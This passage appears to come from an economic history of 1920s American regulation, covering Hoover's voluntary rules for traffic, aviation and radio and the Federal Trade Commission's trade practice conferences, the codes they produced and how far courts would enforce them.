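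The Bureau of Standards was more active than the conference reports suggest. It tested automobiles and their parts throughout the 1920s, and Vinsel finds that it was trying to shape markets and make products safer. He describes some of its methods as "slyly coercive" and notes that its own staff called them clever. If he is right, even Hoover's department did not always rely on persuasion with manufacturers.

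Pedestrians fared worse than manufacturers. In 1924 the conference said that cities should require them to keep to marked crossings and, in congested places, to cross only with the traffic. By 1926 collisions with pedestrians made up 60 percent of fatal traffic accidents, and the conference recommended fines for those who broke the rules. It followed with a model ordinance for cities, prepared in 1927 and 1928. The conference's sponsors included street railways, insurers and the National Safety Council, so Longreads' *The Year That Cars Took the Roads Away from Pedestrians* (2014), which draws on the historian Peter Norton, goes too far in arguing that the conference put private cars first because its biggest participants all came from the automobile industry. But an executive of the Chandler Motor Car Company chaired the committee on public relations, an official of the American Automobile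 Association chaired the committee on traffic control, and no association of pedestrians helped to pay for the meetings.

### Aviation

Commercial flying in 1921 consisted largely of stunts at county fairs, where fatal crashes put the public off flying. Anyone could fly an aircraft without a federal licence or inspection. Careful companies therefore suffered for the recklessness of other pilots, and an association could not restrain those pilots by threatening to expel them, because they were not members.

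Aircraft manufacturers and other supporters of aviation asked for federal regulation. At the end of 1921 Hoover told a congressman that aviation was the only industry that wanted it. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, considers this an exaggeration, because Hoover knew of other industries that did. Lee finds that Hoover encouraged the aviation industry to develop its own solutions through trade associations, which would then work with the government to carry them out. In 1922 Hoover held a conference with manufacturers, engineering societies and experienced pilots, and a committee of the conference helped his department's lawyers draft a bill.

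The aviation industry wanted government services as well as rules. An airline needed lighted routes, emergency landing fields and weather reports. A company that paid for these would also help its competitors, because any pilot could follow the same lights. Hoover compared aviation to shipping, for which the government had long provided lighthouses and charts. Engineers completed a voluntary Aeronautical Safety Code in 1925, but a voluntary code could not provide beacons or stop dangerous pilots from flying.

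Congress took four years to act because, Hoover recalled, the subject was too technical to stir the public. In 1925 General William Mitchell's noisy campaign to unify the military air services brought attention to aviation. Hoover used the occasion to have Coolidge appoint a board of inquiry, which adopted Hoover's recommendations. The Air Commerce Act became law on May 20, 1926, and made the Commerce Department responsible for licensing pilots, certifying aircraft, making air traffic rules and running the airways.

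Before the Act, private companies had operated only 369 miles of regular air services, and the Post Office had flown about 3,000 miles of mail routes. By 1929 the government had improved 25,000 miles of airways, and 6,400 licensed planes were flying more than 25 million miles a year. The industry had asked for the law and prospered under it, though some of the credit belongs to government mail contracts, which paid for much of the growth. Hoover also reported that only three of the 25 accidents that killed or injured people in the second half of 1927 happened on the regulated airways, but that comparison proves little without the miles flown on and off them.

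### Radio

When two radio stations transmit on nearly the same frequency, a receiver within range of both picks up a jumble of the two programmes, often with a loud whistle. This was a minor problem when Hoover took office, because radio was mostly a telegraph for ships. Then broadcasting began. In February 1922 his department estimated that more than 600,000 people owned receivers, up from fewer than 50,000 a year earlier, and within about six months there were 320 stations.

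The only law governing radio was the Radio Act of 1912, which required stations to have a licence from the Secretary of Commerce. On February 27, 1922, Hoover brought together broadcasters, equipment makers and government agencies, and they agreed to treat him as umpire until Congress passed a better law, whether or not he had the legal power to act as one. He set aside separate bands for broadcasters, the armed forces and amateurs. Stations were still weak enough for distant cities to use the same wavelength, so for a while he could find room for every station. He held further conferences in 1923, 1924 and 1925, and his department limited broadcasting licences to three months so that no station could claim its wavelength as permanent property.

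Each station gained from the arrangement as long as the others kept to it, because listeners could then hear its broadcasts clearly. The government also backed this consent with some force. The Los Angeles evangelist Aimee Semple McPherson ran a station whose signal drifted across the band, and when she ignored repeated warnings, a federal inspector sealed it. She telegraphed Hoover to call off his "minions of Satan", but eventually hired a radio manager the inspector had chosen.

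Hoover's legal authority was already doubtful. In November 1921 he had refused to renew the licence of a New York wireless telegraph company because he could not find a wavelength on which it would not interfere with other stations. The company sued, and the D.C. Circuit ruled in *Hoover v. Intercity Radio Co. Inc* (1923) that he could choose the wavelength that would cause the least interference but had to license every applicant who met the terms of the Act. From then on he could not limit the number of stations. By November 1925 almost 600 stations occupied every channel in the broadcast band, many of them sharing, and 175 more applicants were waiting.

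The Zenith Radio Corporation had one of the worst assignments. Its licence allowed its Chicago station to broadcast on 332.4 metres for two hours a week, from ten to midnight on Thursdays, and only if General Electric's Denver station did not want the time. In December 1925 Zenith moved to 329.5 metres, a wavelength that Hoover's department had left to Canada, and broadcast outside its permitted hours. The government then prosecuted the company.

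Zenith did not dispute the facts, but it won the case, *United States v. Zenith Radio Corporation*, on April 16, 1926. Judge James Wilkerson held that Congress had written the regulations into the Act and had given the Secretary no power to add to them. The Act's wording on hours was ambiguous, and a court could not convict anyone of a crime that the law had not clearly defined. Wilkerson also could find no rule from Congress for dividing time between Zenith and General Electric, and he doubted that the Constitution allowed an official to divide it without one.

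Wilkerson's reading was hard to reconcile with the 1923 decision, which had let the Secretary choose wavelengths. Hoover asked the Attorney General for advice and was told in July 1926 that he could not assign wavelengths to stations or limit their power or hours. According to a 1943 Supreme Court opinion, almost 200 new stations went on the air by February 1927 and used whatever frequencies they liked, while existing stations changed frequency and increased their power and hours at will. Listeners in crowded areas often could not hear any station clearly.

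Some broadcasters turned to the courts. In November 1926 an Illinois judge protected the *Chicago Tribune*'s station from a newer station that had moved too close to its frequency, because the *Tribune* had been using the frequency first. Other courts might eventually have built a system of private rights on such rulings. Hoover had opposed private ownership of wavelengths since 1922, and the decision gave Congress another reason to act quickly if it wanted to keep the airwaves public.

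Hoover had proposed a bill in 1924, and another had died between the House and Senate in 1925. He blamed the delay partly on the success of his conferences, since members of Congress kept telling him, "It is working well, so why bother?" Congress passed the Radio Act in February 1927. It created a five-member Federal Radio Commission, which could assign frequencies, power and hours according to the "public interest, convenience, or necessity". That phrase was the standard that Wilkerson had found missing, though a vague one. The Act also required applicants to give up any claim to own a frequency. In November 1928 the commission put a new national frequency plan into effect.

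### When voluntary rules lasted

The history of simplified practice suggests that voluntary rules last when each firm gains by following them. The elevator code suggests that they also last when a public body later enforces them. If so, voluntary rules should fail when a firm can gain by breaking them and nobody can stop it.

Radio fits this proposition best, though the proposition alone doesn't explain the timing. Zenith had plenty to gain by defecting from the day it received its two hours a week, and so did every other station with a poor assignment. Yet the system survived for more than three years after the appeals court had weakened Hoover's authority, and it also survived Zenith's defection. It collapsed only when a judge and then the Attorney General made clear that nobody would punish the next station to move. The arrangement had depended on a belief in Hoover's power as well as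 on mutual advantage. As the band became crowded, the stations last in line benefited less from cooperating, so the arrangement depended more on that belief.

The elevator code's long life is weaker evidence for voluntary cooperation than it seems. Manufacturers gained from uniform rules, insurers pressed for them, and cities already had inspectors, so nobody can tell how well the code would have fared with only one of these advantages. The headlight standard is more informative because individual firms did not gain from it. Engineers had agreed on it and states had adopted it, but it had little effect where officials did not enforce it. Adoption by a legislature is therefore a poor measure of a safety code's success.

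Aviation is a weak test of voluntary cooperation because the industry sought a law before it had tried to follow its own code. Its request for a law is evidence, though, that firms do not always prefer voluntary rules. Careful operators wanted the government to restrain reckless ones and to provide airways that no operator would have built alone.

The conference asked carmakers to improve their cars but did not say how much or by when, so a manufacturer could leave the brake pedal where it was without breaking any promise. The advice could stay in force indefinitely without making pedestrians safer, and pedestrians, who had the most to gain from better cars, were not the people buying them.

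## How did a trade practice conference produce an approved code?

After an industry adopted rules at a trade practice conference, the Federal Trade Commission approved, reworded or rejected each one and published those it kept as a code for the whole industry. Hoover's traffic conferences, by contrast, urged carmakers to redesign their cars and then left the matter to them.

### From creameries to a separate division

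No statute provided for these conferences, which the Commission at first called trade practice submittals. It held the first one with creameries in Omaha in October and November 1919. According to Winerman and Kovacic, the creameries' rules forbade untrue statements about a competitor's policies or methods, certain commissions of more than three cents, and the supply of free cream cans to farmers, which the creameries called "a tremendous waste".

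The Commission could already act against a firm that lied about a rival. The rule against free cans was different because it restricted one way that creameries competed for farmers' cream. The cans may have been wasteful for the creameries as a group, but a farmer who lost his free can had to pay for one. The Commission consulted only representatives of the industry, so farmers had no vote on the rule.

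The early submittals had several purposes. Sellers of rebuilt typewriters used one in February 1920 to define the word "rebuilt". The Commission used others to discover unfair methods of competition that it then prosecuted. In 1920 it also used one to try to settle whether manufacturers could fairly promise to compensate a buyer if prices fell after a sale. It sent thousands of questionnaires about these guarantees but never finished the submittal.

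For seven years the Commission held only two or three conferences a year. In 1926, the year after Humphrey joined, it set up a separate division to run them. The Chamber of Commerce of the United States, a national business federation, endorsed the conferences in May 1927 and began its own work to support them.

### From application to vote

The Federal Trade Commission (1929) described the procedure in its annual report for the year ending June 1929. An industry could apply for a conference through its trade association or another representative group. The division's staff then made a preliminary inquiry into whether the practices in question were unfair to competitors or against the public interest, and whether a conference was the best way to rid the public of them. The staff reported the facts and the law to the commissioners and recommended what to do.

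The Commission also wanted to know whether the rest of the industry supported holding a conference. If enough firms did, it invited every member of the industry. It promised to discuss practices, not individual offenders, and compared the industry's position to that of a "friend of the court" rather than the accused. It added that attending did not imply guilt. Without such assurances, few companies would have come to a government meeting to discuss secret rebates.

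A commissioner presided, but the delegates elected their own secretary, discussed the practices, drafted resolutions and voted on each one separately. Separate votes let an industry settle what it agreed on and return to the rest later. When makers of paperboard and boxes met in Chicago in November 1928, they adopted most of their rules unanimously but could not agree on price discrimination or sales below cost. They met again in New York 20 days later to finish those two rules.

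The division reported the proceedings to the full Commission, which sorted the rules it kept into two groups. The Commission affirmatively approved Group I rules because they condemned conduct it already regarded as unlawful. It accepted Group II rules only as expressions of the trade, so breaking one was not in itself unlawful.

The guarantees against falling prices show why an industry might want a Group II rule. The Commission had dismissed its cases against the guarantees and never found them unlawful. In 1928 makers of millwork, such as doors and window frames, adopted a rule condemning them, and the Commission accepted it in Group II. This let the millwork makers publish their disapproval with the Commission's knowledge, although the law did not support it.

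In fiscal 1929 a code was complete once the Commission had ruled on it. By the following year the Commission was sending the approved rules back to the industry, which had 30 days to propose amendments. Companies could then object when the Commission had changed the meaning of a rule they had voted for.

The industry was the only outside party with a second say in the rules. By 1941, the Commission also published a draft of the rules and held a public hearing where anyone affected could object, including people outside the industry. It described that procedure in *Control of Unfair Competitive Practices Through Trade Practice Conference Procedure* (1941), a monograph for a congressional inquiry, the Temporary National Economic Committee. The Commission's accounts of the procedure in 1929 and 1930 mention no public hearing.

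### The barn-equipment code

Thirteen Midwestern makers of barn equipment sent delegates to a conference in Chicago on May 1, 1929. Commissioner Garland Ferguson presided, assisted by M. Markham Flannery, the director of the conference division. The delegates elected R. H. Klumb secretary and adopted a set of resolutions. On July 11, the Commission announced that it had kept 11 of them.

The Commission placed six rules in Group I, covering secret rebates, discrimination in selling prices, inducing a breach of contract, fraud and misrepresentation, defamation of competitors, and adherence to published prices. Most of this conduct was already legally risky. The rule on published prices is harder to explain, because no law obliged a company to follow its own price list. In the grocery code, the Commission justified a similar rule on the theory that secret departures from open terms were a form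 of price discrimination.

The five Group II rules covered employment, arbitration, blanket contracts, discrimination in freight and cartage charges, and the definition of a "qualified distributor". A manufacturer that refused to arbitrate, or that sold through distributors its rivals considered unqualified, broke no law. The Commission could therefore do little more than record the industry's preference.

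The Commission struck out the industry's ninth resolution, in which the manufacturers had approved the practice of sending one another their current price lists, with the terms of sale and every later change. The Commission gave no reason in its summary of the barn-equipment code, but in February 1929 it had already rejected a nearly identical resolution from makers of woodworking machinery. It told them that under existing law it could not accept an agreement to circulate prices unless the agreement was limited to past transactions. It gave the paperboard makers the same answer that month.

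Ferguson had also presided over the woodworking-machinery conference, with Flannery assisting him, so both men should have known in May that the Commission would probably reject the barn-equipment resolution. The delegates adopted it anyway. The Commission valued keeping the meetings voluntary, and the presiding commissioner evidently did not stop an industry from voting for a rule that was likely to fail. The staff and the other commissioners checked for unlawful rules afterwards, when they read the resolutions.

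Sometimes the Commission could make a rule acceptable by changing who would receive the information. It first accepted a price-list rule from the fabricators of reinforcing steel, then reconsidered it. In the new version, the industry approved of each member "independently publishing and circulating to the purchasing trade his own price lists". Buyers could use such lists to compare offers, whereas the barn-equipment makers had wanted to send their price lists to one another.

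### Selling groceries below cost

The grocery trade was too large and divided to discuss its business around a table, as thirteen companies could, so the Commission had a committee plan its conference. It asked the leading national associations of manufacturers, jobbers, wholesalers, retailers and chain stores each to send a member and a lawyer to the committee. Seven associations did so, and the committee drafted resolutions for the conference to debate. More than 700 people attended the conference in Chicago on October 24, 1928, with Commissioner Charles Hunt presiding.

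They condemned selling any article "at or below delivered cost", except on special occasions and for "recognized economic reasons". Under this rule, a shopkeeper who regularly sold sugar at cost to attract customers would have been competing unfairly, even if he did not want to hurt anyone and no rival lost business. The resolution did not specify who would decide which economic reasons were recognized.

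The Commission replaced that wording with its own. Under the version it approved on January 16, 1929, selling below cost was unfair only when a firm did it "for the purpose of injuring a competitor and with the effect of lessening competition". The shopkeeper with the cheap sugar could now keep selling it unless somebody showed both that he meant to injure a rival and that his sales had reduced competition. The rule no longer covered sales exactly at cost. The grocers had voted for something close to a minimum price, and the Commission turned it into a rule against predatory pricing, or selling at a loss to drive out rivals.

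The Commission also split one resolution between the two groups and combined two others into a single rule. It approved Group I bans on commercial bribery, deceptive advertising, deceptively filled containers, and joint action to unjustly exclude a manufacturer, merchant or product from a market. Group II included complaints about firms that used their buying power to extract unjust terms or made customers buy several products to get one.

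The Commission applied its test for sales below cost inconsistently. Five weeks after it announced the grocery code, it approved a paperboard rule that prohibited all sales below cost except those made to match a competitor's price. The rule did not require an intention to injure or an effect on competition. The Commission added a note explaining that persistent sales below cost would bankrupt the seller, and that occasional ones might lead to price discrimination if the seller charged other buyers more to make up the loss. It also defined cost to include every item that should enter into it, so a firm that covered its materials and wages but only part of its overheads could break the rule.

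In the first Group I rule of the petroleum code, the industry called the lending or leasing of gasoline pumps and tanks "unsound and uneconomical" and said it should end as soon as conditions allowed. Oil companies commonly supplied this equipment cheaply to retailers who agreed to use it only for the company's own brand. The Commission had tried to stop those arrangements, but the Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it in 1923. Winerman and Kovacic recount that the Court found that retailers could afford to buy their own equipment and that the public benefited when it was easy to enter the business. Six years later the Commission still put the industry's objection to such leasing in Group I, which it reserved for unlawful conduct, although the industry had described the practice in the rule only as bad business.

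### More conferences than the Commission could review

The Commission held 31 conferences in fiscal 1929, 15 of them in May and June. In fiscal 1930 it held 57, nearly half of the 125 it had held since 1919 (Federal Trade Commission, 1930). When the year ended, it had authorized another eight and was handling applications from 23 more industries.

The commissioners had to travel a lot to keep up with the conferences. In the last week of May 1930, three of the five presided over conferences in Utica, Chicago and New York. That same week, Flannery himself chaired a meeting of portable fire extinguisher makers in Cleveland.

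The Commission's review of the rules took longer than the meetings themselves. It had dealt with the grocery code in 12 weeks, but makers of face brick, who met in March 1929, waited almost seven months for a decision, and makers of metal lath (the mesh that holds plaster to a wall) waited almost ten. The Commission's annual report for fiscal 1930 listed 27 of the year's 57 conferences as still awaiting its announcement. Five of those industries had met only in June, but the paper-bag makers had met on December 3.

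An industry in this position had voted for its rules without knowing which ones the Commission considered lawful, so members might start following a rule that the Commission later struck out. The barn-equipment makers, for instance, could have begun exchanging price lists in May and learned in July that the Commission would not accept the practice.

The Commission usually reported how much of an industry had taken part. The table gives these figures for some of the fiscal 1929 conferences, with the number of rules the Commission placed in each group.

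| Industry | Participation | Group I rules | Group II rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gypsum | 98 percent of tonnage | 13 | 8 |
| Petroleum refining | More than 95 percent | 7 | 14 |
| Steel office furniture | More than 80 percent of volume, 65 percent of firms | 6 | 9 |
| Plumbing and heating | 80 percent | 7 | 5 |
| Lime | About 70 percent of tonnage | 11 | 7 |
| Range boilers | 60 percent of volume | 5 | 10 |
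| Rebuilt typewriters | 50 percent of volume, about 5 percent of firms | 2 | 0 |
| Barn equipment | 13 companies | 6 | 5 |

These figures make some of the conferences look more representative than they were. Most of the figures measure volume of business, so a few large firms could account for a high percentage. In the typewriter trade, about one firm in 20 helped to decide what every seller could call "rebuilt". The figures also include firms that were represented only by their associations. The Commission reported that 80 percent of retail grocers, by volume, took part in the grocery conference, but most of those grocers cannot have been among the 700 people in the room.

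The Commission asked only for a "sufficiently representative number" of firms and had no fixed threshold, unlike the Commerce Department, which had an 80 percent rule for lists of sizes. The folding-box makers who took part in the paperboard conference accounted for only 40 percent of their trade's tonnage. The Commission recorded this as satisfactory because the trade consisted of many small plants scattered across the country.

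### Who was missing

The chain stores took no active part in the grocery conference because, a representative of their association explained, the association was newly organized. Their absence mattered because independent grocers commonly blamed chains for cutting prices, and the conference voted for a rule against low prices. The Senate had ordered the Commission to investigate the chains, including whether they owed their growth to real savings in cost. By rewriting the rule, the Commission protected the chains from a restriction that they had not been at the conference to oppose.

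Consumers had nobody in a similar position. The Commission's summaries of the 31 conferences of fiscal 1929 mention manufacturers, brokers, wholesalers and retailers, but no delegate who spoke for consumers. Outsiders might have stood in for them at some meetings. The National Better Business Bureau, the government's Bureau of Standards and two retailers' associations sent representatives to a conference of knit-underwear makers in November 1928. Retailers had some interest in honest labels because they dealt directly with customers.

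Even so, the underwear makers adopted a weak rule. They agreed not to use the word "wool" for a garment unless its wool was distributed throughout the body fabric. This stopped a manufacturer from putting wool in one part of a garment and advertising all of it as woollen. But the rule set no minimum amount, so a mostly cotton garment could satisfy it if its small amount of wool was spread throughout the fabric. The Commission approved the rule in Group I. Thompson had objected to a similar definition in the shellac case.

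In 1929 the Commission defended its procedure by arguing that the legitimate interests of business were "in perfect harmony with the true interest of the public", and that whatever injured one undoubtedly injured the other. If "legitimate" excludes every interest that conflicts with the public's, the first claim is true by definition and does not help a reviewer judge a rule. The second is an empirical claim about industry, and the codes provide evidence for and against it.

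The claim holds up well for rules against deception. Spice grinders agreed that a container for two ounces of ground spice should have a capacity of no more than 145 cubic centimetres. Honest packers no longer had to compete with half-empty boxes, and customers could better judge what they were buying. Jewellers agreed not to call a diamond "perfect" if a normal eye could see flaws in it through an ordinary jeweller's loupe. Dealers in barbers' supplies condemned a scheme in which some houses gave barbers products containing alcohol in return for receipts that overstated the quantity. A house could use those receipts to persuade the government that it needed large amounts of alcohol for manufacturing, then divert the surplus to bootleg liquor. In each case, honest firms were losing business to dishonest ones, and a rule that helped the honest firms also served the public.

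The Commission argued that companies could turn the cost of wasteful practices into profit without raising prices to the final buyer. That could happen when a firm stopped paying bribes, but hardly when it stopped giving discounts, so the argument is much weaker for rules about prices. The Commission asked industries what their codes were worth and printed the answers as evidence of success. A representative of the steel-furniture industry predicted a gain of $2 million a year from ending "ruinous discriminatory price cutting", at least part of which would have come from customers who had been paying the lower prices. The secretary of a petroleum association estimated $75 million to $100 million a year, but warned that any estimate was largely a guess.

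The procedure also saved the Commission work. Charles March, who presided over many of the conferences as a commissioner, later estimated that the programme had spared the Commission thousands of individual complaints. In *Origin and Powers of the Commission*, March (1934) put the total at about 150 conferences and between 1,500 and 2,000 approved rules, which he said industries had mostly observed well. He was speaking at the opening of another conference and had reason to praise the method, but the saving was probably real, since one meeting could deal with a practice that a hundred firms shared.

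Winerman and Kovacic, who both worked at the Commission when they wrote their history, consider the conferences a sound idea that the agency sometimes carried out badly. They base this mainly on the early submittals, such as the creameries', and add that the problems grew as the programme expanded. The codes of 1929 largely support their view. The Commission rejected five rules from the plumbing trade and five from the jewellers, and it refused to let makers of woodworking machinery agree on the most they would pay for a customer's old machine. But it treated sales below cost differently for grocers and paperboard makers, and it accepted new applications faster than it could review the results.

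Their judgment is too kind in one respect. Better execution would have made the Commission's decisions quicker and more consistent, but it would not have given consumers a say, because the procedure had no role for them. The Commission let the makers of barn equipment write their code without hearing from a farmer, whereas the Commerce Department had let highway engineers help choose the standard paving bricks.

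## What did the Commission's approval bind firms to, and what did it protect them from?

The Federal Trade Commission's approval of a code imposed no new legal duties on firms and could not legalize an agreement that the antitrust laws forbade. No statute provided for the conferences, so holding one gave the Commission no added authority over an industry.

### Breaking a rule

Suppose a maker of barn equipment paid a dealer a secret rebate in 1930, when his industry's code condemned secret rebates in Group I. The Commission had to charge him with an unfair method of competition under section 5, as it would have without a code, rather than with breaking the code. He could deny both that he had paid the rebate and that paying it was unlawful. After a hearing, the Commission might order him to stop. If he carried on, it had to ask a federal court of appeals to enforce the order, and there he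 could again dispute the Commission's reading of the law.

By placing a rule in Group I, the Federal Trade Commission told a manufacturer in advance what it would argue. This was useful because the Commission explained its decisions badly. When it dismissed complaints in 1920 and 1921, its published explanations included "Charge not sustained" and "No reason assigned". A manufacturer could learn more from a short list of condemned practices in the language of his own trade. In its report for fiscal 1930, the Commission said that many businessmen had first learned at a conference that their usual methods were illegal.

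In its monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, the Commission called Group I rules mandatory even for firms that had refused to take part in the conference, because the obligation came from the statutes. But the Commission could be wrong about what the statutes required, and section 5 covered only interstate commerce. In 1920 a court of appeals overturned an order against the Ward Baking Company, which gave customers a free loaf with each loaf they bought, because the Commission had not shown that interstate commerce was involved. A corner grocer who sold sugar below cost to his neighbours was probably beyond the Commission's reach for the same reason, despite the grocery code's rule on such sales.

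A Group II rule bound nobody by itself. By 1941 the Commission was printing a note above these rules to warn that it could act if ignoring one resulted in unfair competition or deception, but a firm in that position would have been breaking the law anyway. The Commission had once gone further, in the 1928 cottonseed-oil code, by accepting a rule that made secret violations of even Group II rules an unfair method of competition, but it rescinded that rule the following May.

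These weaker rules made up a large part of the codes when the programme was growing fastest. The eight fiscal 1929 codes in the earlier table contained 58 Group II rules and 57 Group I rules. By 1941 the Commission described the codes as mostly mandatory, putting Group I's share of a typical code at about 90 percent, but that description does not fit the 1920s.

A legislature could make conference rules enforceable where the Commission could not. California did this within the state for the rules on produce exchanges, according to the Federal Trade Commission's report for fiscal 1929.

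### What the courts would enforce

Judges did not have to accept the Commission's reading of section 5. In *Federal Trade Commission v. Gratz*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1920, the Commission had ordered a seller of steel ties for cotton bales to stop making customers buy its bagging too. The Commission had found that the seller held 75 percent of a regional market for ties and that buyers often could not get them elsewhere. The Court disregarded this evidence because the original complaint had not mentioned the seller's market share. It confined section 5 to conduct that people already condemned and held that the courts would ultimately decide what the section covered.

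This was a serious obstacle for the codes, because industries often used them to condemn practices that were merely expensive. Creameries disliked giving away cream cans and oil companies disliked lending gasoline pumps, but voting against these practices did not make them fraudulent or oppressive.

The legal support for Group I rules varied with their subject. Rules against false labels had the strongest support because eight of the nine Supreme Court Justices had upheld the Commission's power to stop a hosiery company from deceiving consumers in 1922. Support for rules against price discrimination was much weaker. In 1923 and 1924, the federal appeals court in New York overturned orders against the Mennen Company and two biscuit makers, which had refused some groups of retailers the prices they gave to wholesalers or chain stores. The court held that the Clayton Act did not cover harm to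 competition among a seller's customers. The Supreme Court rejected that view in a private lawsuit in 1929. Still, *The Federal Trade Commission* (MacIntyre and Volhard, 1970) counts three price-discrimination cases that reached the courts before 1936, all of which the Commission lost.

The Commission brought only one case over sales below cost between March 1921 and March 1925, and dismissed it. A firm that broke the paperboard industry's broad rule against such sales would therefore have had a good chance of defending itself. The grocery rule was easier to justify because its test was narrower.

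In 1931 the Supreme Court weakened even the rules against deception. The Commission had ordered the Raladam Company of Detroit to stop misrepresenting what its supposed cure for obesity could do. The appeals court objected that the law of unfair competition protected honest dealers. It saw the deception of a customer as evidence that a dealer had suffered, whereas the Commission had treated harm to the customer as sufficient. The Supreme Court also ruled for the company, holding that "unfair trade methods are not per se unfair methods of competition". The Commission had to show that competitors had suffered. MacIntyre and Volhard point out that the Commission had asserted this in its decision without evidence.

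After *Raladam*, the Commission could still enforce a labelling rule if honest firms had lost sales to a dishonest one and would testify about it. Industries that asked for conferences often had such firms. Enforcement would have been harder if a whole trade used the same misleading label, because there might have been no honest competitor to injure. In 1938 Congress removed this difficulty by extending section 5 to deceptive practices. It also made the Commission's orders final after 60 days unless the firm appealed, and set penalties of up to $5,000 for each violation. The Commission had none of these powers when it approved the codes of the 1920s.

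### The meaning of "shellac"

The Commission could make an industry's standard binding on a firm by writing it into an order. The varnish cases show how this happened and what customers could lose as a result.

In August 1923 the Commission ruled against Dings & Schuster, a partnership that had sold varnish containing rosin and similar gums as "White Shellac". The order, published in the Federal Trade Commission's decisions, allowed the partners to use "shellac" for an impure product if the label also named the ingredients and gave the percentage of each. Customers could understand such a label without knowing the trade's vocabulary.

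The Commission took a different approach in October 1924, when it voted three to two for the revised Don-O-Lac order, which used the terms "compounds" and "substitutes". The majority drew on the trade association's standards but did not copy them exactly. The Commission adopted the new standard without evidence of what customers understood by "compound". Thompson and John Nugent, a former senator from Idaho, opposed it.

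The majority's approach had some merit. If every seller used the two words the same way, painters and shopkeepers could learn them, and a maker of pure shellac would be less likely to lose sales to a diluted product. But a householder might not know the difference, and might even think a "compound" was an improved shellac. The Commission could have asked some buyers what they understood the words to mean. Instead it relied on an agreement among sellers, who stood to gain from a respectable name for their cheaper goods.

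The order legally bound only Don-O-Lac, but other varnish makers could see from it what the Commission was likely to demand of them, whether or not they belonged to the association.

### The printers' letter

Companies also hoped that approval would protect them from prosecution. Edward Hurley's letter to the United Typothetae of America, the printers' association, had not provided that protection.

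Hurley wanted businesses to understand their own costs, and under his influence the Commission published a widely distributed brochure on uniform cost accounting. He sent letters of approval to the printers and to other groups. He left the Commission at the end of January 1917.

The association he had encouraged had about 5,100 members in the United States and Canada and more than 120 local organizations, according to the Federal Trade Commission's complaint. It used its members' figures to calculate a standard cost for each operation in a print shop. It also distributed a price list, which gave uniform selling prices and recommended percentages of profit for printers to add to the standard costs. The Commission alleged that about 4,000 members used the cost system, that about 5,000 used the price list, and that the association kept urging other printers to adopt the list.

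A printer could use the standard costs to see whether his own shop was wasteful. But if he added the recommended profit to those standard costs, he would arrive at the same price as every other printer who did so, even if his own costs were lower. According to the complaint, the association taught printers how to charge "adequate prices". It paid for the campaign partly with money from makers of paper, presses, type and ink. It published its contributors' names, and the Commission alleged that this led other suppliers to pay for fear that printers would stop buying from them.

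The Commission had disavowed Hurley's letter before it issued the complaint, so the printers gained nothing by continuing to rely on it. On August 17, 1923, the Commission held that the printers had cooperated to raise, fix and maintain prices, and issued the order that Gaskill had drafted. Hurley had left more than six years earlier, and none of the five commissioners had served with him.

The printers may have read too much into the letter. Hurley had approved plans for cost accounting and information sharing, which did not necessarily include a list of selling prices. Even a letter that clearly covered the list would have given them little security. The Commission could change its mind about section 5, and neither the Justice Department nor a customer suing for triple damages had to accept its opinion of the Sherman Act. The printers' main protection was that the Commission could only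 order them to stop using the list and could not fine them for having used it.

An industry that held a conference had better assurance than the printers, since the full Commission reviewed its rules, but it still had no immunity. In its monograph for the Temporary National Economic Committee, the Commission said that firms were glad to follow Group II rules once its acceptance of them had assured firms that they could properly do so and cooperate with others. In the note printed above the rules, however, the Commission encouraged only cooperation "in accordance with existing law". Firms therefore still had to decide whether their cooperation was legal, although they had come to the Commission partly to settle that question.

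### Approval in advance

In a speech in May 1922, Gaskill proposed a law allowing provisional approval, which would have reduced this uncertainty. The printers could have submitted their price list before using it. If the Commission had approved the list and later withdrew its approval, the printers would presumably have had to stop using it but would not have been punished for relying on the approval.

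In 1908 President Theodore Roosevelt promoted a bill to give certain protections to mergers and agreements that a federal bureau had cleared. MacIntyre and Volhard quote an early historian of the Commission, who wrote that business groups supported its creation partly because they expected it to tell them in advance whether a plan was legal. But the 1914 law that created the Commission did not give it power to protect a plan it approved.

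Congress did create an exemption for exporters. Under the Webb-Pomerene Act of 1918, competitors could cooperate in foreign trade if they formed an association and registered it with the Commission. By June 1930, 57 associations were filing papers, and the Commission reported that associations operating under the Act exported $724.1 million of goods in 1929. The export law makes it hard to argue that Congress meant the trade practice conferences to give similar protection without mentioning them. Congress also had an obvious reason to treat exports differently, because foreigners would pay most of the cost if exporters agreed to raise prices.

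Gaskill's plan would have given firms more certainty, but at some risk to their customers. The Commission would have had to judge each agreement before seeing its effects, relying heavily on what the applicants told it. If it approved a harmful agreement, customers might have paid higher prices for years without being able to sue for damages. The courts could have corrected some mistakes, but only if someone with enough money and information brought a challenge.

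In 1924 Hoover proposed that he and Gaskill meet like-minded officials to work out a complete revision of the laws on restraint of trade. Gaskill lost his seat early the next year, and Congress did not give the Commission the power he had asked for.

### Who checked whether firms complied

The Commission relied heavily on competitors to report violations. By 1941 firms reported suspected violations to it directly or through their trade association, and some industries had a special committee for this work, though these committees had no governmental powers. The arrangements were less settled in the 1920s. When makers of face brick voted in 1929 to set up a trade relations committee, the Commission would not accept the resolutions as part of the code, but said it did not object to the committee. Some trades already had their own investigators, such as the paint and varnish industry's Unfair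 Competition Bureau, which was sending complaints to the Commission by 1923.

Competitors knew their trade well and had good reason to report a rival who was taking their customers by fraud. They were less likely to learn about a secret rebate, because both the seller and the buyer benefited from hiding it. They also had little reason to report a practice that profited the whole industry at its customers' expense. The Commerce Department's committees could survey shipments to learn how many bricks matched the standard sizes, but no similar survey could count secret rebates.

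The Commission's small staff could not have done much checking. In 1924, only 35 of its lawyers worked in the office that handled litigation. In 1922, seven major cases occupied 21 of its 28 trial lawyers, leaving seven for everything else. The companies in those cases often had teams of elite lawyers. In the four years from March 1921, the Commission brought 549 cases, more than half of them about deception.

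These staffing figures date from before the conferences multiplied, but the Commission's later caseload was also small compared with the number of firms its codes covered. In fiscal 1930 it opened 1,505 preliminary inquiries and issued 172 formal complaints and 48 orders. These totals include every kind of case, so they do not show how many began with a broken conference rule.

The Commission could not always enforce its orders. In 1924 it ordered U.S. Steel to stop charging customers for freight as if all its steel came from Pittsburgh. The company did not contest the order, but according to Winerman and Kovacic it apparently flouted part of it. The film company Famous Players-Lasky did not appeal a 1927 order against making cinemas buy its films in blocks, but when the Commission later asked a court to enforce the order, the court refused. A firm that broke a code could reasonably expect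 a long wait before it faced any penalty.

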